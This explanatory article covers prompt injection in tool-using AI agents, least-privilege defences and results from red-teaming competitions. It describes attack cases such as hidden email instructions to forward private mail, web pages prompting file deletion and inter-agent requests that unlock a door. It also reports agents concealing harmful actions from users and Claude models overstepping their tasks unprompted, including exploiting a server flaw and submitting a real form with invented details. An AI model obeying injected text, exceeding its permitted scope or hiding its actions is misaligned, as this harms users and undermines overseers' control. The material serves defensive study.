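# How prompt injection in tool-using AI agents leads from broken rules to leaked data and unauthorised actions, and how least privilege limits it

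## Agents, permissions and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can operate other software. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the model may call, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. People use agents to sort email, browse the web, write code and answer customers. Nearly all of this work involves reading text that somebody else wrote, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend.

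The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues described the variant that matters most for agents, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document and waits for a model to read them. The problem has outlasted several generations of models. In December 2025 OpenAI said that such attacks on AI browsers would probably never go away (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

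### One request, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. Before the model produces anything, the program around it assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a context made up of the user's request, every earlier tool call with its result, and a system prompt in which the developer explains the agent's job and tools.

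From this the model generates either a final answer or a request to call a tool. Here it will probably request a mailbox search with today's date. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and ordinary code on the developer's machines or Anthropic's carries out the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for its models, in which the application sends a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes it, sends back the output, and receives an answer or more calls.

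If the search finds twelve messages, the program adds them to the context, which already holds the system prompt and the worker's request, and runs the model again on all of it. The model may then call a tool to open an attachment, which repeats the loop, or it may write the summary and stop. Every part of the context, including the twelve messages, can affect what the model does next.

### Instructions that arrive as data

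Suppose one of the twelve messages comes from a stranger and contains a hidden passage telling the agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, uses this case to illustrate indirect prompt injection. The stranger has no password and no direct access to the agent, which reads the hidden passage while carrying out the worker's innocent request.

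The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by who carries out the attack. In direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who can alter something the model will read, and the victim is often the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for third-party attacks. This narrower definition suits a personal assistant, whose user has little reason to attack it, better than a company's public help desk.

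It is hard to guarantee that even a capable model will ignore instructions it finds in an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why to engineers who know the older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the worker's request and the stranger's sentence as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token from that sequence.

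Current chat formats label each passage as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and some companies train their models to rank these sources. The labels help, but models do not always follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer a passage's source more from its style than from its label.

Researchers can measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building this separation into a model's architecture, uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenters add an unrelated instruction to either part and compare the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. Models separate the two only to a degree, whereas the database fix works whatever the attacker types.

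Even a much better score would leave a problem, because agents often should take direction from what they read. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent that sets out to summarise a bug report, finds that the bug depends on another one, and sensibly decides to read about both. Tool documentation, too, is meant to change how an agent behaves. On their account, a useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the new direction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble establishing the source.

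Kim and colleagues describe an even harder case, which they call data injection. A user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it, and the agent finds one that an attacker wrote. The guide doesn't need to contain any message addressed to an AI, because the user has already asked the agent to follow it. A filter that looks for commands aimed at the model may well find nothing wrong.

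David C concludes that programmers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He suggests that designers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In practice, this means assuming that some injections will succeed and asking what the agent can do when one does.

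### Rules in the prompt and permissions in software

The worker's employer may have anticipated this and written into the system prompt that the agent must never send mail outside the company. The model reads that rule in the same context as the stranger's instruction and could follow either. It will usually obey the employer's rule, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the input and its surroundings. If a check correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for inputs that get through the other 1%. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, makes the related objection that a defence consisting only of a prompt relies on the component under attack to enforce the rules.

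Alternatively, the employer could set the mail server to reject any message from the agent to an outside address. This is a permission, a limit that software outside the model sets on what the agent can read or do. The model can only request actions, and the software checks each request before carrying it out. No wording in the context changes the result of that check, so the server would reject these messages even if the model were completely hijacked.

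OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares AI agents to human customer service staff. A company gives its staff rules about refunds, expects some customers to lie anyway, and has a separate system limit how much each employee can refund. When the rules fail to prevent a bad refund, the limit keeps the loss small. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection that does little harm when an agent is tightly confined and has a few narrow tools could expose data or lead to unauthorised changes when the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

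Enforced permissions work only if programmers write and configure them correctly. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, says that access controls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, are only as good as each implementation of them.

Permissions are also coarse. A mail server can check an address but not whether the worker would have wanted the message sent, so an agent allowed to write to colleagues can also send them something damaging. Christodorescu and colleagues note that when an agent operates a web browser, it is hard even to state the limit in terms of clicks and keystrokes, because a click on one button looks much like a click on another. Rules in words can express intentions that software cannot check, so they are worth keeping, but they are a poor safeguard for anything the operator must not lose.

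### Whose identity the agent uses

Before software grants a permission, it normally needs authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines what that party may do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry about both in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST. Their questions on authentication cover what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity and how to issue and revoke its keys. Those on authorisation cover how an agent should act "on behalf of" a person and how to grant it the minimum permissions it needs when its actions are hard to predict. These were open questions for the agency in February 2026. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for online identity, likewise counts delegated authority among the long-term problems that highly autonomous agents raise.

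Prompt injection usually defeats authorisation while leaving authentication intact. The worker has signed in, the agent belongs to the worker, and the mail server correctly recognises the account when the agent forwards the sensitive messages. But the agent is following a stranger's instruction with the worker's authority, which stronger passwords would not prevent.

An agent's authority depends on the identity it acts under. Agents are commonly run with the user's own credentials, which is convenient and lets them open whatever the user can open, but nothing more. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on identity for agents, warns that an agent with a person's local account can impersonate that person and act with broad access, which makes it harder to tell afterwards who did what. The article recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to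 the person or system that operates it.

The other arrangement is a service account, a shared identity under which software acts, often with wider access than any one user has. For example, a company assistant might answer all employees' questions using an account that can open every folder in the document store. The store checks authorisation on every request, but the check always passes because it covers only the service account's rights. Unless the assistant's builders add their own check of each user's rights, a junior clerk can get answers from the same documents as the finance director.

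Static API keys, the secret strings that programs present to online services, create a similar difficulty because, as NIST explains, they give broad access to whoever holds them and do not prove who that is. Booth and colleagues add that an agent may combine material from several sources, and somebody then has to decide how sensitive the combination is and whether the user may see it.

### Three outcomes, and three limits an agent can exceed

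One possible result of a successful injection is policy bypass, where the agent breaks a rule it was given in words, whether or not it exceeds any permission. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's AI assistant to discuss a forbidden subject, quite possibly without causing anything worse.

Data exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. It requires an outbound channel, a route by which the agent's output can reach an outsider. Email is the obvious example, but NIST also records attacks in which the model leaks data through a request to a web address the attacker controls.

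Privilege escalation is access or action beyond what is allowed. An agent that deletes a user's files because of instructions in a web page has done something the attacker had no right to do, even though no data has leaked. The stranger's email to the office worker could produce all three outcomes at once. NIST also lists attacks that only stop a system from working properly.

A definition of escalation as going "beyond what is allowed" must specify whose permissions set the limit, and the literature is not consistent about this. Kim and colleagues use the attacker's permissions. Escalation occurs when an outsider gains access to the user's private data, or gets the agent to perform actions that require the user's permission. An attack can therefore count as escalation even if the agent does only what the user could have done personally.

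A second possible limit is the user's rights. An agent exceeds it when it shows users documents, or performs actions for them, that their own accounts would not permit. The company assistant could easily do this because its service account can read every document. It could happen without an outside attacker, if an employee asked a question whose answer was in a document they were not allowed to open.

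In most cases, the task's needs set the tightest of the three limits. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. It needs no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session, although the user has much more. Any further access would violate least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires.

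In the mailbox example, an action can exceed some of these limits but not others. Suppose the agent runs under the worker's account and, prompted by the stranger's message, forwards the worker's salary letter to the stranger. This exceeds the attacker's rights, because the stranger had no right to the letter. It also exceeds the task's needs, because summarising the morning's mail does not involve sending anything. But it stays within the user's rights, because the worker may read that letter and send it to anyone. If the agent instead ran under a service account and forwarded a letter from the personnel director's mailbox, which the worker cannot open, it would exceed the user's rights as well.

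An employer who limited the agent to each worker's own permissions would therefore protect the director's letter but leave the worker's exposed. To protect the worker's letter too, the employer would have to remove the agent's ability to send mail while it is only summarising, or restrict where it can send mail.

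## Why one flaw can have several consequences

In the mailbox example, the same email from the stranger could expose one letter, two letters or nothing, depending on which account the agent used and whether it could send mail. An injection changes what the model tries to do, and the agent's permissions determine which attempts succeed.

Suppose the same hidden passage reaches three agents, and each model makes the same mistake of following it. The first agent can only show text to its user, so the worst result is a false summary or a remark that its operator had forbidden. The second can also read private files and send messages, which makes a leak possible. The third can delete files as well, so its user may lose them.

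If an attempted injection succeeds with probability p, and the worst action the agent's permissions allow would cause harm H, the expected harm from that attempt is at most p × H. Better training and filtering reduce p, and tighter permissions reduce H. A low p protects less against an attacker who keeps trying. If p is 1% and the attempts are independent, a hundred emails have a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts don't increase H, however, because the agent has the same tools each time. David C advises designers to judge the impact of an injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

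*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, treats the two factors as separate mechanisms. It calls the model's failure to separate commands from content "instruction boundary collapse". It calls the other mechanism "authority amplification via tools", because an agent with tools can do far more than a model that only produces text. The survey classifies boundary collapse as the main cause of indirect prompt injection, and amplification as the main cause of harmful tool calls, which boundary collapse makes worse. This is a way of sorting the literature, and the survey does not measure how much each mechanism contributes. It traces authority amplification to a story about a compiler.

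### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. They could also give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers wanted statistics on which language features people used. They had the compiler record these in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX, and gave the compiler a licence to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system let it write over the billing records, and Tymshare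 lost them.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a fault in each. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to ask for that. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the licence.

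Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer lent it the right to write to the customer's files, and the licence gave it the right to write to SYSX. It needed the first for debugging output and the second for statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using for a given file. The operating system therefore allowed any write that either source permitted.

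Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler then tried to open BILL on the customer's authority, it would correctly fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to supply, and could not make the compiler write to it just by naming it. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, built an operating system on this principle, so he was also making the case for its product.

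Like the compiler, an AI agent acts for someone who may lack the permissions it holds. When the agent requests a file, the document store checks the agent's rights but has no record of whose text prompted the request. Hardy's point about the licence also applies to agents. An agent that only summarises email may be reasonably safe until someone gives it a tool for sending messages, and that person may never look at the part of the program that reads strangers' mail.

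The comparison is limited because someone who injects text into an agent's context may control more than Tymshare's customer did. The customer could choose one file name, and whatever name he chose, the compiler would still only compile a program and write debugging output. The attacker may influence which tool the agent calls, with what arguments and in what order. The attacker may also be a stranger with no right to use the agent, whereas the customer was entitled to run the compiler.

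The repairs also work less well for a model than for a compiler. A programmer could make the compiler always use the customer's authority for debugging output. A model given the same choice would decide based on a context that includes the attacker's text, and could choose wrongly. This is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable".

Capabilities are more robust because no wording can give an agent a reference it does not hold. But an agent may legitimately hold one capability to read a private letter and another to send mail, and a hijacked model could use the two together to leak the letter.

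David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is close to what Hardy wanted. An agent reading email from strangers would then have a stranger's privileges, which in most offices means almost none. The rule is attractive because nobody has to detect an attack, but the agent could no longer file the message, check the calendar or do most of the other things people want an email assistant to do.

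### One principal with every tool

In computer security, a principal is a party to which a system assigns permissions. Operating systems and browsers divide their work among many principals so that a fault in one does not expose everything. Kim and colleagues point to a rule for web browsers that allows a component to have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. They argue that agents normally have no such divisions. By default, an agent is a single principal that can access all its data and call any of its tools at any time.

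Any part of the context can affect the model's next step, so text from a web page can affect how the agent uses any of its tools or permissions, including those unrelated to the web.

In one example, a user asks an agent for a summary of recent news. The agent searches the web and finds a page containing hidden instructions to delete the user's files. Summarising news doesn't require access to those files, but the agent also has a tool for running commands on the user's computer, perhaps for another job. The attacker controls only a website but can reach the command tool through the agent.

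Kim and colleagues explain why designers must assume that untrusted text could control an agent's tool calls, even though most text does not. In ordinary software, engineers can trace data from an untrusted source and block it before it reaches a sensitive operation. In a language model, every input influences the output to some extent. Measuring how much is difficult and usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not give. A security system outside the model therefore cannot tell which calls a web page caused, so it has to treat every call made after the page entered the context as possibly the attacker's.

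One response is to split the agent into several, each with a few tools. Kim and colleagues propose a version with one agent for trusted data and a restricted one for everything else. A system split this way needs checks on requests between agents as well as on tool calls, because one agent can get another to misuse its tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a smart home where a web-search agent had no access to the door lock but a second agent did. The search agent, which came from an untrusted developer, sent a message asking for the door to be unlocked, and the lock agent unlocked it. Indirect injection into a search agent that was not malicious had the same effect. In both cases the lock agent was the deputy in Hardy's problem, because it used its own access on behalf of an agent that had none.

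### Misleading data

So far the attacker's text has contained instructions. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from data injection, such as the fake installation guide. They divide data injection into two types, based on what the false data affects.

In an unsafe data flow, the attacker's text ends up in the arguments of a tool call or in the final answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some news and email a summary to a colleague. If one of the articles contains a falsehood or a link to a fraudulent site, the agent may put it in the email. The agent has called the tools the user wanted, in the right order, but the colleague receives the attacker's material from an address they trust.

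In an unsafe control flow, the data determines what the agent does next. The installation guide is an example, because the agent itself turns the guide's text into commands while trying to carry out the user's request.

In data injection, the agent may pursue exactly the user's goal but rely on false information, so an injection does not always change what the agent tries to do. Hardy's customer similarly damaged the billing records without telling the compiler to attack them. He supplied a name the programmers had not expected, and the compiler processed it as usual. Training a model to ignore stray commands would not help much in such cases, but limiting which files it can write to would work against both injected commands and misleading data.

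### A formal definition of escalation

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation in a way that covers all these attacks. They measure it against what the task needs, which is the tightest of the three limits an agent can exceed. In their model, an action is a call to a particular tool with particular arguments, or a message to another agent. T_q is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's query q. An agent escalates its privileges if any action τ it generates while working on the query is outside that set (τ ∉ T_q).

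Suppose an agent has tools to search a mailbox, open an attachment and send a message. The worker asks it to summarise this morning's email, which includes a message with a meeting agenda attached. T_q then contains two actions, searching for this morning's messages and opening the agenda.

| Action the model requests | In T_q? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for this morning's messages | Yes | The summary depends on them |
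| Open the agenda | Yes | The summary should cover it |
| Search for salary letters | No | The task needs the tool but not this search |
| Send a salary letter to a stranger | No | The task does not involve sending anything |
| Send the finished summary to a colleague | No | Possibly helpful, but the worker did not ask for it |

The third row shows why Ji and colleagues include the arguments. A permission to search the mailbox would cover both searches, though only one is part of the task. T_q also changes with the request. If the worker asks the agent to summarise the email and send the result to that colleague, T_q includes the last action but still excludes the salary letter.

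Let P be the set of actions that the software permits. During any one task, a hijacked agent can carry out an escalation only if it is in P but outside T_q, the set of actions the task needs. Perfect least privilege would make P equal to T_q, leaving no room for escalation. But an employer who sets permissions once has to make P large enough for everything the worker might ask on any day, so most of P will be unnecessary for any single request.

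Ji and colleagues define escalation so that an action counts once the model generates it, even if the software then refuses to carry it out. A request to mail the salary letter would be an escalation even on a server that blocks it. This is reasonable for judging a model's behaviour, but only requests that the software carries out matter for judging harm.

More seriously, nobody has a list of what T_q contains. Ji and colleagues call the set "oracle-defined", meaning that its definition assumes someone who knows the right answer, and they acknowledge that the set is often unknown in advance. What the task requires can depend on what the agent reads, as with the bug report that turns out to depend on another one, and an attacker may have written some of that text. There may also be several equally short ways of doing a job, so that no single smallest set exists. Ji and colleagues' own defence,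 SEAgent, labels tools by properties such as sensitivity and blocks suspicious paths between them, without trying to compute T_q.

Including the arguments makes the definition more accurate but harder to enforce. In another demonstration, a homeowner asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Text that an attacker has put in that message leads the agent to use the attacker's ID instead. The agent calls the right tools in the right order, but the attacker can now get into the house. This is an escalation under the definition, because the right action contained the daughter's ID. A program could recognise it only if it already knew her ID, which the owner had asked the agent to look up.

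Some harmful actions also fall inside T_q. If a user asks an agent to follow an installation guide that an attacker controls, the request, read literally, requires running the attacker's program. Ji and colleagues do speak of the user's intent, which would rule this out if the user intended to install something safe. But the oracle then has to know what the user meant as well as which steps the task needs.

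The gap is wider when the user lacks the right to see the data. Suppose a junior clerk asks a company assistant for the finance director's salary, and the assistant runs under a service account that can open the payroll file. Opening that file is necessary to answer the question, so it belongs to T_q and does not count as escalation under a literal reading of the definition. But the clerk has still learned something the company meant to keep from them. The assistant's access therefore has to be limited by both the task and the user's rights.

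### Escalation without an attacker

Ji and colleagues limit the scope of their work by assuming that tools come from a trusted source, that agents escalate only when hostile input from outside prompts them to, and that a single agent is itself trustworthy, though a system of several may include agents with untrusted system prompts. The second assumption makes attacks easier to study, because any escalation in a test must then be caused by the attacker, but it is too optimistic as a description of current agents.

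Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web-fetching tool. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, writes that nobody had asked the models to do these things. The form was for sending tips to a police department, and the model filled it in with invented information.

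Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. As Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report therefore shows that agents sometimes exceed their task unprompted, but not how often.

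Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports how often a model exceeded its intended scope in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond that scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers had asked for hacking, deliberately left internet access on, and used a version without the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how office assistants behave. In a September 2026 assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic wrote that the models had acted only to solve the exercises they were given, had in some cases tried to stop the task, and were unlikely to show this kind of misaligned behaviour in ordinary use.

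These cases contradict the second assumption but fit the definition, because Ji and colleagues count an action outside T_q as escalation even when an agent takes it independently. Their assumption simply leaves such actions out. A defence that reacts only to hostile text would miss them, whereas withholding a permission stops a mistaken action as surely as a malicious one. The data behind a fee is a harder case. If the task could not be completed without that data, getting it was arguably inside T_q, although its owner had not agreed to give it away.

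### What a leak requires, and what a change requires

Leaks and unauthorised changes depend on different permissions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails, because the attacker has no private data to take, no way to reach the model, or no channel for sending the data out.

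The trifecta makes a leak possible but not certain, because the model may still ignore the attacker's instructions. All three parts are needed for injected text to leak data to outsiders, but other leaks can happen without them. The clerk who learns the director's salary, for example, gets it in the assistant's ordinary answer, with no hostile text and no message leaving the company.

People can easily fail this test without noticing. An email tool can supply all three capabilities, since a mailbox contains private messages and messages from strangers, and the tool can send replies. Willison also warns that data can leave through very many channels. A tool that can load an image or call an online service can send data out in the request, and so can a link that the agent gives the user to click. Willison (2026) makes the same point about the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude chat, where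 a researcher found a gap in the rules on which addresses the tool could open. MCP adds to the difficulty by encouraging users to combine tools from different suppliers, none of whom sees the whole set.

According to Willison, companies have usually fixed reported leaks by closing the outbound channel. This is sensible because it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. But it doesn't prevent the injection, so the agent can still carry out any other injected instructions that its permissions allow.

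An unauthorised change requires only untrusted content and a tool that can change something. In the example from Kim and colleagues, the attacker's web page causes the agent to delete the user's files, and the attacker needs no reply. The smart-home attacker needs the door to open but needs no data. Hardy's customer destroyed the billing records without reading them. An agent with no access to private data and no connection to the outside could pass Willison's test and still do this kind of damage.

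Willison quotes a broader rule from a 2025 paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input "to trigger any consequential actions". This covers deleting a file and unlocking a door as well as sending a letter. It also rules out some things people want. For example, a homeowner could not ask an agent to read a message and let in the person it names, because the message would determine who gets in.

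## What attack competitions and benchmarks have measured

Researchers have mostly measured how often models follow an attacker's instructions. They build a simulated mailbox, shop or code repository, give an agent tools that could do damage there, and count how often an attacker gets the agent to do one specified thing. They usually grant permissions wide enough for the attack to work, because otherwise the test would record no successes. The results are therefore estimates of p, the chance that an injection succeeds. They contain little information about H, the harm it could then do, because the researchers chose the permissions themselves.

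### How a test scores an attack

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers can run on any new model. Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established the usual design. In InjecAgent, the attacker's text arrives in the result of a tool call, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the tools the attacker wanted. Some cases involve direct harm to the user, and others involve data theft, which counts only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker.

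AgentDojo pairs a user's legitimate job with an attacker's goal in a simulated environment that the agent can change. Afterwards, a program inspects the environment to determine whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also records whether the agent finished the user's job, so researchers often use it to test defences.

Early benchmarks came with a small set of handwritten attacks, and *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, notes that most published success rates still come from such sets. A real attacker whose text fails will write another. Researchers who let attackers adapt in this way have repeatedly overturned reassuring results. *AutoPI* therefore reports its success rates alongside the number of attempts the attacker was allowed.

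A success rate also depends on whether the tester counts successful attempts or scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. If an attacker tries 200 texts in one scenario and only the last one works, the rate is 0.5% by attempt and 100% by scenario. People call both figures the attack success rate.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules, for prizes totalling $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. AI judges initially decided whether attempts had succeeded, and human experts reviewed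 appeals.

In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt told it to look up only the current user's record, and the attacker, posing as an ordinary user, tried to see another patient's. The lookup tool accepted any patient's number, so the rule in the prompt was the only barrier. An attacker who got past it caused a policy bypass, a leak and access beyond the user's rights in a single step. If the software had checked the requested number against the user's own, the agent could still have broken its rule by requesting another patient's record, but it would not have received it.

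In another scenario, which involved no private data, a sales agent had instructions to charge no more than the legal limit of $35 for a vial of insulin. The attacker tried to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each. Here too, a price limit in the sales software would have stopped the sale, whatever the model's output.

The organisers sorted the scenarios by outcome. The rates below are successes as a share of user sessions.

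| What the attacker wanted | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| A prohibited action through a tool | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Pursuit of an objective that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | no figure | 7.0% |
| All outcomes | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in every category where both rates were reported. The difference was greatest for prohibited actions, where indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often. An agent that reads strangers' email and acts on it is exposed to indirect attacks.

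In the table, indirect attacks obtained actions more than twice as often as prohibited content, but this does not establish that models are worse at resisting attacks that seek actions. The categories contained different scenarios, and a few easy ones could have raised a category's rate. Participants also chose where to spend their time. To isolate the effect of the outcome, researchers would have to change only the attacker's goal and keep the agent, its job and the position of the attacker's text the same. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method of this general kind, from a study that tested 14 models with adaptive attacks and isolated one variable at a time.

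The participants were volunteers competing for money, some highly skilled and others presumably beginners. Their success rate reflects that mix, and it cannot be used to estimate how often criminals attack agents or how often they succeed.

### The follow-up competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform, limited to indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The agents used ordinary tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface by mouse and keyboard in 8.

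The harmful actions were close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the mailbox, but the user could miss an expensive deadline. A permission check would probably allow the action, because an email assistant may well need permission to mark messages as read.

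In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. In seven scenarios only the action counted, and in two only the answer did.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These rates count only attacks in which the agent's answer also concealed the harmful action, so they are lower than the rate at which attackers controlled the agent's actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed it in about a quarter of the attempts in which it took the harmful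 action. The higher rate for actions is more relevant to an operator worried about a deleted file or a stolen password, because the damage happens whether or not the user notices.

However, the attackers had unusual advantages. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact tool call and arguments that would count as success. A stranger emailing a company would have to guess which tools its assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn of conversation. The bound does not cover attacks that develop over several turns, which were outside the contest.

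### Why the two competitions' rates are not comparable

The 12.7% success rate from 2025 is not directly comparable with the later range of 0.5% to 8.5%, because the 2025 figure is per user session and the later ones are per attempt. Per attempt, the rate was about 3.4% in 2025, across 1.8 million attempts, and 3.2% in the follow-up, so these figures do not show that agents became much safer.

These two nearly equal numbers don't establish whether anything improved, because the tests differed. The follow-up required concealment in most scenarios, which lowers its rate. It also left out direct attacks, which had succeeded less often in 2025, and told attackers exactly which action to aim for. Both of these changes probably raise its rate. The organisers also removed exact duplicates from the later data, wrote new scenarios and tested mostly newer models. Separating the effect of better training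 from these differences would require running the same attacks, under the same rules, on old and new models.

### Nearly identical texts with different goals

The competitions also provide evidence on whether leaks, forbidden actions and broken rules come from one weakness or several. After the 2025 contest, the organisers looked for similar successful attacks aimed at different behaviours. They converted each successful single-message attack into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Some of the resulting groups covered at least five behaviours and two models.

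An attacker could adapt one of these texts by changing only the part that stated the goal. It caused violations in 58% of all behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

The follow-up produced a similar result with newer models. Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant had written a group of 63 nearly identical submissions that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

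These attacks often still worked when their goal was replaced. This is good evidence that leaks, purchases and forbidden text all depend on a shared weakness in how models decide which instructions to follow. If each depended on a separate weakness, replacing the goal should usually have made the attacks fail.

The experiments support the claim that one flaw can lead to several kinds of harm, but they don't show that all injections exploit the same flaw. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, most successful attacks were highly specific to one behaviour and one model, so there are many weaknesses besides the shared one. The researchers chose these attack texts because they worked widely, and an average text would do much worse. Two attacks that look alike can also succeed for different reasons in different models.

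Attacks also carried over between models, mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model may therefore have a way past most others. A company that runs several agents on different models can't assume they will fail independently.

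### Results for current models

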